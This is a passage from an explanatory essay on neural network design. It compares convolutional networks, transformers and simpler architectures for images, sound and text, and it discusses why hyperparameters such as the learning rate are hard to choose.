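Goldblum and colleagues then gave a convolutional network data unsuited to it. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into a small picture, with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the assumptions behind convolution were wrong. The network still predicted the labels well, and the researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a general bias towards simple solutions. Language models with random weights showed a similar bias before any training, producing repetitive strings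 such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than expected by chance.

One of their experiments joined two image networks that suit different amounts of data. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did better on small training sets, and a much larger transformer did better on ImageNet. The combined learner computed

c × (transformer's output) + (1 − c) × (GoogLeNet's output)

and paid a penalty of λc², so that it used the transformer only as far as the data justified. It did well on both small and large sets, and nobody had to choose between the two networks by hand.

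This removes the no-free-lunch theorem as an argument for P1, but it does not refute P1. A convolutional network that learns about airline delays does better than chance, but matching the best specialised model is a much higher standard. Only experiments can show how much a specialised architecture gains on real tasks, and the most informative ones compare convolution with an architecture that assumes much less about images.

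### How a transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer for translating text. The input is a list of tokens, which can be words or parts of words. A trained table turns each token into a list of numbers, and all of these lists have the same length.

The network then adds a second list of numbers to each token, based only on the token's position in the input. Without this list, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same three tokens to the network.

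Next comes attention, which lets tokens draw information from each other. Three trained tables turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for what it passes on. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, then

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. QKᵀ holds the match between every query and every key, found by multiplying their entries in pairs and adding the products. Softmax turns each row of matches into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each match and dividing by the total.

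In an example with invented numbers, the sentence is "dog bites man" and d = 4. The query of "bites" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "dog", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "bites" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "man".

| | dog | bites | man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the query of "bites" | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Divided by √4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| First entry of the value | 20 | 10 | 0 |

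The first entry of the result for "bites" is 0.665 × 20 + 0.245 × 10 + 0.090 × 0 = 15.75, and the other entries are computed the same way. "Bites" now carries information that came mostly from "dog". The network does the same calculation for "dog" and "man" in parallel.

The formula divides matches by √d because they tend to grow as queries and keys get longer. Without this division, "dog" would get a weight of 0.87 in this example. If queries and keys had hundreds of entries, one token would often get nearly all the weight, and the slopes that training relies on would shrink almost to nothing.

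A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own tables. It adds their result to the original tokens, then passes every token through the same small fully connected network. The next layer repeats the procedure.

A convolutional filter reaches only nearby pixels and weights them the same way in every picture. Attention can connect any two tokens from the first layer on, with a strength that depends on what they contain, and nothing in the formula makes nearby tokens more important than distant ones. One built-in assumption remains, that the same tables of weights can process every token, much as convolution uses the same filter at every position.

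Its freedom is expensive. Since every token has a match with every other, doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of matches.

### Photographs cut into patches

If every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph were a token, each head would compute 50,176² ≈ 2.5 billion matches in every layer. The Vision Transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), avoids this by cutting the photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and one trained table turns each patch into a token. An extra token collects the information the last layer uses to predict the category. The rest of the model is almost exactly a transformer for text.

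The network started with random position information for each patch and had to learn which patches were neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar position information, which also reflected the rows and columns of the grid. Supplying the two-dimensional grid in advance didn't help. In a quick test of accuracy, the network scored 64.2% with a simple numbering of the patches, 64.0% with the grid, and 61.4% with no position information. Some heads in the early layers also learned to draw mainly on nearby patches, as a convolutional layer has to.

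Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained the network, meaning they first trained it on general data. They used three collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and Google's JFT-300M. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on the task of interest, which was sorting pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures it classified correctly.

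| Pre-training photographs | Base (86 million weights) | Large (307 million) | Huge (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 77.91 | 76.53 | – |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| JFT-300M, 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

The larger networks gave no benefit until there was enough data to train them. With ImageNet alone, the transformers scored below the convolutional networks in this study, which were ResNets, but with JFT-300M they scored higher. At a higher image resolution, the Huge transformer reached 88.55%, compared with 87.54% for the best ResNet, and took about a quarter as much processor time to pre-train.

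Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network on random subsets of JFT-300M with 9, 30 and 90 million photographs, and on the full set, to find how much data the transformer needed to do better. They compared a small transformer with ResNet-50, which takes slightly longer to run. The transformer did much worse with 9 million photographs and better with 90 million or more, so it overtook ResNet-50 somewhere between those sizes. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

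They also found that transformers needed a half to a quarter as much pre-training computation as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy. Putting a few convolutional stages in front of a transformer helped the small networks but made no difference to the large ones. With the most computation they tried for these hybrids, a hybrid and a pure transformer both scored 87.12%.

Better training can shift the crossover, however. For the subsets, Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed. They used the version of each network that did best on validation data during training, but took no other extra measures against fitting the training data too closely. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, used a later training recipe and got 82.8% from the Base transformer with ImageNet alone and patches of the same size, almost five points more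 than in the table.

Such recipes add knowledge about pictures, among other things. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes a version of DeiT, an influential recipe from 2021, in which the transformer also learned from the outputs of a trained convolutional network. This technique, called distillation, let the transformer acquire some of the tendencies of a convolutional network without having any convolutional layers.

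### Taking out more of the structure

If data can replace built-in structure, an even plainer network should also catch up. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) removed attention as well as convolution. Its network also begins with patches and arranges them in a table with one row per patch. One small fully connected network processes each column to mix information between patches, and another processes each row to mix information within a patch.

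Trained on ImageNet alone, the Base version of Mixer reached 76.4% accuracy, three points below a transformer of similar size and ten below the best convolutional network. After pre-training on JFT-300M, the largest version reached 87.94%, between the best ResNet and the Huge transformer. Mixer also improved more with each increase in data than either of the other two architectures.

Tolstikhin and colleagues then scrambled the pixels in the same way in every picture and trained the networks from scratch. When they rearranged the patches and the pixels inside each patch, Mixer did exactly as well as before, while a ResNet did much worse. When they scattered pixels across the whole picture, Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. The 45% drop shows that Mixer still had a built-in assumption that the pixels in a patch belong together.

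Bachmann and colleagues also did without patches. Their networks were stacks of fully connected layers that took in the whole picture as one list of numbers, so scrambling the pixels of every picture in the same way would make no difference.

| Network | Trained on | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Test task's own training pictures | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Fully connected | 12 million other photographs first | 95.5% | 51.5% |
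| ResNet-18 | Test task's own training pictures | 93.2% | 69.7% |

Bachmann and colleagues take this as evidence that scale can make up for a missing inductive bias. On CIFAR-10 it did, although the network needed 12 million extra photographs to outscore a small ResNet trained on 50,000. On ImageNet the network remained 18 points behind. Part of that gap may be due to resolution, because only the fully connected network was given pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. But the scores in the second row come from averaging predictions over 100 croppings of each test picture, which partly compensates for the network's weakness on off-centre objects.

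They also worked out how best to divide additional computation between larger networks and more training data. For their networks, the ideal number of weights grew as C^0.35 and the ideal number of training pictures as C^0.65, where C is the amount of computation. With 100 times as much computation, a network should therefore have 5 times as many weights and train on 20 times as many pictures. For transformers trained on text, an earlier study had found that the number of weights and the amount of data should each grow about tenfold. Leaving out built-in knowledge thus mainly increases the amount of data needed.

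Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a transformer needs patches. They made every pixel a token and started with random position information, so nothing in the network marked two pixels as neighbours. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures, a network with 22 million weights classified 86.4% of pictures correctly with single pixels and 83.7% with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. Single pixels also did better on shrunken ImageNet pictures, in estimating depth from a photograph, and in generating images. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a vision network does not need a built-in preference for nearby pixels. Patches save computation but make the network somewhat less accurate.

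They still needed weight sharing. In another test, they kept the 16 × 16 patches but swapped pixels between them in the same way in every picture. Once nearly every pixel had moved, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. They attribute the drop to using one table of weights for all 196 patches, which makes sense only if the patches resemble each other. After the swaps, each patch was a different jumble of pixels. But transformers for text also share weights between tokens, so weight sharing is not specific to vision. A transformer on single pixels contains hardly anything that an engineer would have to change for another modality.

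The tests on single pixels used small pictures to limit computation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, ran the experiment at full size, with 50,176 tokens per photograph. They replaced attention with Mamba, a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. As the patches shrank from 16 pixels wide to a single pixel, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 82.6% to 84.6%. Smaller patches also mean more computation per photograph, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from removing the assumption. For medical images, however, *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the best width varied between one and four pixels, depending on the network.

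### Convolution with equal resources

These results show that a network can do without convolution if it has enough data, but not that convolution becomes a handicap. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had compared a new architecture with ResNets, a design from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that used design choices developed since then and competed well with the leading vision transformers.

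In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then gave convolution the same resources. They pre-trained NFNet, a convolutional design published at about the same time as the Vision Transformer, on about 4 billion labelled photographs without changing its architecture. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and compared it with published transformers that had trained on 3 billion photographs.

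| Network | Type | Pre-training (processor core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

An adjustment to the fine-tuning brought NFNet to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues see "no strong evidence" that pre-trained transformers beat pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair comparison. They take this as support for the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation win in the long run. They acknowledge that transformers may have practical advantages, such as using similar parts for several modalities.

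The comparison is imperfect because the hours for the transformers are estimates and NFNet's design suited the processors Smith and colleagues used. The four networks' scores are also so close that ImageNet may no longer be hard enough to separate them. Still, the results show no sign of the ceiling that Krizhevsky and colleagues suspected convolution might have, or of the early levelling-off that Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw in ResNets.

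With enough data, a network designed for images and one originally designed for text perform equally well on photographs. P1 therefore fails for photographs, because the best networks may have task-specific architectures but do not need them.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most users don't have billions of labelled pictures, and with small training sets convolutional networks still tend to do better than transformers. *InGuard* (2026) describes a detector that spots unsafe pictures while an image generator is producing them. After pretraining on ImageNet and further training on 50,000 examples, convolutional ConvNeXt models scored 91.4% to 92.1% on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, while transformers scored 85.0% to 85.4%. Distillation then added five to six points to the transformers' scores but only about one to ConvNeXt's, which closed most of the gap without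 changing the architecture.

A similar pattern appears in satellite and aerial images. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares two versions of an object detector, one using a convolutional network with 95 million weights and the other a transformer with 97 million. The convolutional version scored 11 points higher on one collection of aerial photographs and had a smaller lead on a larger collection.

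Larger transformers may also make better use of data in some fields. *nnFoundation* (2026) pre-trained networks on three-dimensional medical scans, starting with 630,000 of them. Enlarging the transformer from 205 to 674 million weights improved it substantially, but enlarging the convolutional network from 102 to 696 million brought no consistent benefit, unlike in the experiments of Smith and colleagues. The researchers kept the large transformer and the small convolutional network as their final models.

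Engineers now often avoid choosing between convolutional networks and transformers by passing knowledge from one to the other. DINOv3, a family of image networks that Meta released in 2025, includes both transformers and ConvNeXts, which are convolutional. *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026) explains that the ConvNeXts learned by distillation from the project's main model, a transformer. DeiT did the reverse, training a transformer with a convolutional teacher.

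The clearest recent evidence in favour of built-in knowledge comes from chemistry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. If a molecule turns in space, its energy stays the same and the forces turn with it. Some of their networks had this rule built in, to varying degrees, and one did not. They fitted each network's error to the formula

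error ≈ F × C^(−γ)

where C is the amount of computation and F and γ are constants for each architecture. If built-in knowledge only gave a network a head start, it would change F and leave γ alone. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the more of the symmetry a network had built in, the larger its γ was, so the gap widened as computation grew. To take invented values, if one network has a γ of 0.2 and another 0.3, the ratio between their errors doubles with every thousandfold increase in computation. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded respect for the symmetry did not bring the same benefit.

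Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not include an ordinary transformer, because it became unstable in training when they enlarged it and each of their networks had to fit on a single graphics card. They also cite a 2025 study by Brehmer and colleagues in which networks without built-in symmetry did as well on geometric data as networks with it, given data augmentation and enough computation. The results may differ from those for photographs because the built-in knowledge is more reliable. Turning a molecule never changes its energy, whereas nearby pixels only usually belong together. P1 may therefore hold for tasks that obey an exact law, at least at the scales Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could reach, even though it fails for recognising objects in photographs.

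## One architecture for images, sound and text

The Vision Transformer classifies photographs using an architecture designed for text, with little changed except how data enter the network. A spectrogram is also a grid of numbers, so it can enter the same way. If the results are good, photographs and recordings can share an architecture, even when each has its own weights. In that case, the contrast between vision and speech in 2015 no longer supports P1.

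### From photographs to spectrograms

In 2021 Yuan Gong and colleagues at MIT cut spectrograms into squares, 16 frames wide and 16 mel bands high, and passed them to a Vision Transformer. Their network, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), had no convolutional layers. It identified 98.1% of the words in a test of short spoken commands and 95.6% of the clips in a test of everyday sounds. On AudioSet, a collection of about two million labelled YouTube clips, averaging the predictions of several such networks gave a mean average precision of 0.485, then a record.

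AST started from the weights of DeiT, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, rather than random weights. Its designers averaged the input weights for red, green and blue, because a spectrogram has only one channel, and resized the position information to fit the new grid. A single network trained on all of AudioSet scored 0.459 with the image weights and 0.366 without them. On a subset about a hundredth of the size, the scores were 0.347 and 0.148. So the architecture could process sound, but a good part of its accuracy came from training on photographs, especially when labelled recordings were scarce.

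*SSAST* (2021) says that AST's need for so much labelled data limited its practical use, and describes a version that learned from unlabelled recordings. During training, some patches of each spectrogram were hidden, and the network had to pick out the missing patches and reconstruct them. The pre-trained network was then used to label sound events, spot keywords, recognise emotions and identify speakers.

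These tasks all attach a label to a sound, but transcription needs an output of unknown length. Deep Speech 2 handled this with recurrent layers, the CTC loss and a separate language model. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) used none of these three, relying instead on a transformer close to the original, which was designed for translation. Its input is 30 seconds of sound as a spectrogram of 3,000 frames, which two small convolutional layers reduce to 1,500 tokens. One stack of transformer layers, the encoder, processes these tokens. A second stack, the decoder, generates the text one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the text so far.

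OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the internet. Whisper's word error rate on clean audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection was 2.7%, the same as that of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier network fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Across a range of other English recordings, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%.

### The Perceiver and data2vec

AST and Whisper both depend on someone deciding how to group the data into tokens. DeepMind's Perceiver (2021) avoided most of that decision by taking in every pixel. It keeps a list of 512 tokens that belong to no particular part of the input. These supply the queries, while the pixels supply the keys and values. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels then requires

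512 × 50,176 ≈ 26 million matches

per attention operation, compared with 2.5 billion if every pixel had to match every other. The remaining layers work only on the 512 tokens, so their cost does not depend on the size of the input. The same design could take in sound samples, video or points in three-dimensional space.

The Perceiver classified 78.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, about as many as a ResNet-50 or a Vision Transformer trained on the same pictures. When DeepMind scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, but labelled each pixel with its original position, the Perceiver's score stayed the same and ResNet-50's fell to 39.4%. Engineers still had to adapt the network to each kind of data, mainly by changing these position labels, which have two coordinates for a photograph and one for a sound. A follow-up, Perceiver IO, made the output flexible too. It uses a separate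 query for each item of the output, so it can produce one label, a string of text or a direction of movement for every pixel. It took in text as raw bytes and still matched BERT, a well-known text transformer, on a standard set of language tests.

Meta's data2vec (2022) kept a separate front end for each type of input but used the same training objective for all of them. It uses two copies of a transformer, a "teacher" that takes in the whole input and a "student" that takes in a version with parts hidden. The student must predict the teacher's internal numbers for the hidden parts. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The same objective works for images, sound and text because the target is a list of numbers inside a network rather than a pixel, a word or a speech sound.

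Meta trained a separate network for each modality. The image network reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and the text network averaged 82.7 on the language tests, against 82.5 for a comparable network with the usual training. With ten hours of transcribed speech, the speech network had a word error rate of 8.1% on difficult audiobook recordings, compared with 9.5% for wav2vec 2.0. But the engineers hid a different share of each kind of input during training, 60% of an image, about half of a recording and 15% of a text, because image patches and audio frames are much easier to predict from their neighbours than words are.

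### Omni-C

By 2026 researchers were also passing several modalities through the same weights. Lau, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-C*, trained one Vision Transformer on photographs, spectrograms and English Wikipedia text, with about 1.28 million examples of each. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 7 × 7 = 49 patches, a spectrogram of 256 frames and 128 bands becomes 8 × 4 = 32 patches, and a text becomes up to 256 word pieces. Each modality has its own input layer, which turns each patch or word piece into a token of 768 numbers. The network adds position information and sends the tokens through the same 12 layers, whatever the modality. The output then goes to a small network specific to that modality, called a projection head.

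The training needs no labels. The program makes two altered copies of each example, and the network must give the two copies similar outputs and different examples dissimilar ones. If s is the similarity between two copies of one example, the loss is

−log( e^(s/τ) ÷ Σ e^(s′/τ) )

where the sum runs over the similarities s′ to everything else in the batch, including the matching copy, and τ is 0.05. Suppose the matching copy has a similarity of 0.6 and the only other item has 0.5. The fraction is then e¹² ÷ (e¹² + e¹⁰) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Every batch holds a single modality, so the network never has to compare a photograph with a sound.

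Lau and colleagues compared this encoder with three networks of the same design, each trained on one modality. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over nine image tests, four sound tests and four text tests.

| Adaptation to the test | Images: shared / separate | Sound: shared / separate | Text: shared / separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 / 36.4 | 9.9 / 13.0 | 34.7 / 42.7 |
| New final layer only | 63.6 / 64.7 | 34.9 / 33.1 | 61.3 / 60.9 |
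| Fine-tuning of about 12% of the weights | 82.1 / 84.1 | 58.1 / 61.1 | 81.7 / 84.3 |

The separate networks were also Vision Transformers, so the gaps show how much performance was lost by sharing weights, not by sharing an architecture. The separate networks were also modest baselines. After fine-tuning, the one for sound recognised 89.0% of short spoken commands, while AST, with smaller patches and all its weights trainable, had reached 98.1% five years earlier.

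### Tencent's single encoder

*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system from the Chinese company Tencent. It turns documents, photographs, recordings and videos into structured text marked with where or when each item occurs. Most systems of this kind have separate encoders for pictures and sound, and combine their outputs only inside a language model. Tencent's system has a single encoder with about 400 million weights, followed by a language model with 4.5 billion. The layers that turn raw data into tokens hold less than 3% of the encoder's weights. The shared layers began as a copy of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had not been trained on images or sound.

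In a controlled test, Shen and colleagues attached either one shared encoder or two separate encoders to the same language model. The separate encoders, SigLIP-2 for images and SenseVoice-small for speech, had each already been trained on their own modality, and together they had 50% more weights than the shared encoder.

| Encoder | Six general image tests, average | Reading text in images (out of 1,000) | Word error rate, clean speech |
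|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, already trained | 65.8 | 690 | 2.43% |
| Shared, from random weights | 64.5 | 636 | 2.14% |
| Shared, from language-model weights | 65.4 | 767 | – |

The choice of initial weights mattered more here than whether the modalities shared weights. Starting from language-model weights helped with reading but not with every task. On a test of spatial relations, the encoder that started from language-model weights scored 43.4, while the one that started from random weights scored 52.9.

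The finished system scored 96.96 on a leading test of document reading, just ahead of the best specialised system at 96.91. On a sound benchmark, it was the best of four systems at placing events in time but the worst at transcribing speech, scoring 77.9 while the others scored between 83.6 and 84.6. The shared encoder may not be the cause, because the four systems also differ in their language models and training data, and the shared encoder had transcribed clean speech well in the controlled test.

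### A second of sound and a photograph

The following table traces one second of sound and one 448-by-448-pixel photograph through Tencent's system. It assumes the sound is recorded at 16,000 samples a second.

| Step | Sound | Photograph | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 16,000 pressure values | 448 × 448 × 3 = 602,112 colour values | No |
| Front end | Spectrogram of 100 frames × 128 mel bands | None | No |
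| Grouping | Three convolutional layers, each halving both axes | 28 × 28 patches of 16 × 16 pixels | No |
| Conversion to tokens | One table of weights, giving 13 tokens | Another table of weights, giving 784 tokens | No |
| Size of a token | 1,024 numbers | 1,024 numbers | Yes |
| Position | Time only | Row and column | Same formula, different coordinates |
| Main network | 28 transformer layers | The same 28 layers and weights | Yes |
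| Merging | Neighbours in time, two at a time | Squares of 2 × 2, leaving 196 tokens | No |
| Conversion for the language model | Small network, 2,560 numbers out | Small network, 2,560 numbers out | Same layout, different weights |
| Language model | Writes text | Writes text | Yes |

The three convolutional layers reduce the 100 frames to 50, then 25, then 13, and the 128 frequency bands to 16. The last step of the audio front end combines all 16 bands into each token, so a sound token covers all frequencies for about 0.08 seconds, whereas an image token covers one small square of the image.

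The shared layers process tokens from every column with the same attention formula, the same tables for queries, keys and values, and the same small network after each attention step. In four of the 28 layers, video frames can also attend to the sound from the same moment, because frame and sound tokens record time on the same scale.

### What engineers still adapt

Front ends differ because raw pixels and raw sound samples carry very different amounts of information. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels can show an eye or a letter, but 256 sound samples at 16 kHz last 16 milliseconds, less than most speech sounds. A spectrogram followed by convolutions gives the transformer a short list of informative tokens. This front end improves efficiency and accuracy but is not strictly necessary, since the Perceiver can take in raw samples.

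The best patch shape depends on what the axes represent. In tests of AST, tall, narrow patches covering all 128 bands and two frames worked better than square patches of the same area when both networks started from random weights. AST still uses square patches because it starts with weights from a network trained on photographs, and those weights fit only squares.

Position coding must reflect the layout of the data. Text has one axis, an image has two and a video has three. Shen and colleagues point out that naively combining the position codes for sound and images would record a sound's time in the same slots as a pixel's height, as if later sounds were lower down. Their encoder has separate slots for time, height and width, with the last two set to zero for sound tokens. They also tried labeling each token with its modality, but this brought no gain because tokens from the two front ends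 were already easy to tell apart.

Data augmentation depends on knowing which changes preserve the meaning of the data. Lau and colleagues cropped, mirrored, recoloured and blurred their photographs. For spectrograms, where recolouring would be meaningless, they blanked out stretches of time and bands of frequency. In text, they hid random words.

The training objective has proved easier to share. Omni-C uses one loss formula for three modalities, as data2vec did. Tencent's encoder learned from captions and transcripts, so its target was always text. Engineers still tune details such as how much of the input to hide.

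The output stage depends more on the task than on the modality, but the modality can matter in training. When Lau and colleagues replaced their three projection heads with one, accuracy with a new final layer fell from 63.6% to 58.7% on images and by less than one point on sound and text. Their 2026 encoder therefore kept separate parts at the input and output, as did Tencent's.

### Convolution in speech recognition

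Speech engineers were slower than image engineers to give up convolution inside the network. Google's Conformer (2020) adds a convolutional step along the time axis to every transformer layer. Attention connects distant parts of a sentence, and the convolution picks up fine detail in neighbouring moments. Without a separate language model, Conformer had word error rates of 2.1% on clean LibriSpeech recordings and 4.3% on difficult ones, compared with 2.4% and 5.6% for a slightly larger transformer that lacked the added convolution.

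The idea was still in use in mid-2025, when Canary-Qwen, a model from the chip maker Nvidia, led a widely used public ranking of English speech recognisers. Its encoder was a faster variant of the Conformer. General-purpose systems have tended to move the convolution to the front. Qwen3-Omni, which had the highest transcription score in Shen and colleagues' comparison on the sound benchmark, shortens the spectrogram with convolutional layers and then uses ordinary attention, much like Whisper and Tencent's encoder. Leading speech systems therefore still contain convolution, but only some use it in every layer.

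Large systems now usually use a plain transformer for images, even though convolutional networks can match it on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues list the designs of seven other document readers. Six use a Vision Transformer to process the page, and the seventh uses a transformer adapted from a language model.

Attention may not keep this position. *From Models to Systems* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews encoders for images, sound and text that replace attention with state-space models such as Mamba, which are attractive for long recordings because they need less computation. Mamba is also general, with versions for all three kinds of data.

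### Convergence, or specialisation at the edges

Architectures for images and sound have converged, if convergence is measured by the share of weights in parts that have the same design. AlexNet, which classified images, and Deep Speech 2, which transcribed speech, differed in their middle layers as well as in their input and output layers. Tencent's encoder uses the same middle layers for images and sound.

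Measured by design decisions, much of the specialisation has moved to the edges. The mel scale, the shape of a patch, the coordinates and the list of harmless alterations all encode what people know about hearing, sight or language, and most of them involve few weights or none. Many systems also keep far more than a thin layer at the edge. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) call a dedicated vision encoder that feeds a shared network the dominant design for understanding images. They distinguish three arrangements. In late fusion, engineers attach separately trained encoders to a finished language model. In mid-fusion, separate encoders feed a network trained on several modalities together. In early fusion, all modalities enter one transformer as tokens from the start, without separate encoders. An and colleagues regard early fusion as the goal, but many of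 the largest open models they list, such as Kimi K2.5 with a trillion weights, have a separate vision encoder. That encoder is usually a transformer too, so it often differs from the shared network in its weights but not its architecture.

Both readings describe the same networks, and together they narrow P1's claim considerably. The parts that remain specialized are mostly specific to a modality rather than a task. *SSAST* describes one front end that served four sound tasks, and Tencent's two front ends serve ten tasks between them. An engineer can reuse an existing front end for a new task in a familiar modality, but adding a new modality, such as radar, requires a new input layer, a new output conversion, and training the shared weights on the new data. The commenter claimed that nobody used the same network on images and audio because it would not work well. For a shared architecture,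 that claim is false in 2026, even for transcription, although the Conformer's record suggests that a speech-specific addition can still lower the error rate.

Convergence may also have drawbacks. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe two waves of unification, the rise of deep learning around 2015 and then the spread of transformers. They grant that a common tool lets researchers read each other's papers and borrow each other's techniques. But they expect engineers with a ready-made model to consult fewer people who know the field where it will be used, including members of groups it might harm. If all the available methods are alike, scientists also can't check a result by seeing whether a different method gives the same answer. And whoever controls one general model has influence over many areas of life. This last concern applies mainly to shared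 weights, since anyone with enough data and computing power can train a published architecture from scratch.

Fishman and Hancox-Li also warn of path dependency, in which a method stays ahead because existing software, skills and published work support it. Their examples include convolutional networks, which caught up with transformers after receiving similar refinements. AST's square patches, chosen to fit weights trained on photographs, are a small example of path dependency.

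## Why hyperparameters are hard to choose

Even an architecture that suits every kind of data is useless until someone finds hyperparameters that let it train well. According to P2, finding them takes scarce human expertise and has to be done again for each task.

### A search around a search

Training looks for good weights while the settings stay fixed. Tuning looks for good settings, and judges them by the weights that training then produces. If w stands for the weights and h for the hyperparameters, the two problems are

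w*(h) = the w with the lowest training loss, given h

h* = the h for which w*(h) has the lowest validation loss

The second line has to use held-out data. A penalty on large weights makes the training examples harder to fit, so someone who judged the penalty by how well the network fitted those examples would nearly always choose no penalty.

One forward and backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in the inner problem, which can have billions of them. The outer problem may have only six hyperparameters, but measuring the validation loss for one setting of them takes a whole training run. Training also stops short of the true minimum, so in practice w*(h) is the set of weights that training ends with, which depends partly on chance.

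| Kind of hyperparameter | What it governs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | How training turns slopes into steps | Learning rate, batch size, number of steps |
| Architecture | The layers and their connections | Number of layers, neurons per layer, filter size |
| Regularisation | How strongly training discourages memorising | Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step; dropout, which switches off random neurons during training |
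| Data | What the network trains on | Length of a spectrogram's frames, use of mirrored pictures, order of the examples |

Cannell and the commenter disagreed about how many hyperparameters deep learning has. The count depends on what an engineer treats as fixed. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) gives the example of Adam, a popular optimiser whose formula contains a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Other researchers later began to tune that constant.

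### A learning rate slightly too high

Take a network with only two weights, x and y, and the loss ½x² + 50y². The slopes are x and 100y, so the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 100 in the other. A step of gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − η) × x

new y = (1 − 100η) × y

Both weights, x and y, should shrink to zero. With a learning rate η of 0.021, each step multiplies y by −1.1, so y overshoots zero by more each time and after 100 steps is nearly 14,000 times as far from zero as it started. Training converges only if η is below 0.02. At 0.019, y shrinks by a tenth per step, but x shrinks by only 1.9% and needs about 240 steps to get a hundred times closer to zero. At a safer rate of 0.001, x needs about 4,600 steps. The slower of the two weights converges fastest when η is 2/101, or about 0.0198, which is 1% below the point where training fails.

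In a real network, nobody knows the curvatures in advance, and they change during training. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped which learning rates let a small network train. The network had one middle layer of 16 neurons, 272 weights in total, and random training data. He gave its two layers separate learning rates, trained it at every point on a fine grid of these rates, and coloured each point by whether the loss converged or diverged. Zooming in on the border between the colours kept revealing new detail across more than ten orders of magnitude. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives the fractal dimensions of his borders as 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has a dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) finds such a border even for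 a simple loss with an added cosine ripple, once the ripple is strong enough that the loss is no longer bowl-shaped.

Sohl-Dickstein adds that the best settings typically lie near this edge, as in the two-weight example. Close to the edge, a setting can work while others very near it fail. But he found the fine structure only along the edge, and parts of the edge are smooth. Engineers usually compare learning rates that differ by a factor of two or more, and they can choose settings farther from the edge if they accept somewhat slower training. The fractal is more of a problem for programs that try to tune settings by following slopes.

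How much a wrong learning rate matters depends on the kind of training. *Frontier Learning* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, in language models that solve reasoning problems. For two standard methods, a learning rate of 0.000001 did best or tied for best. Rates of 0.000002 and above did worse, and training became unstable, with accuracy falling to almost zero.

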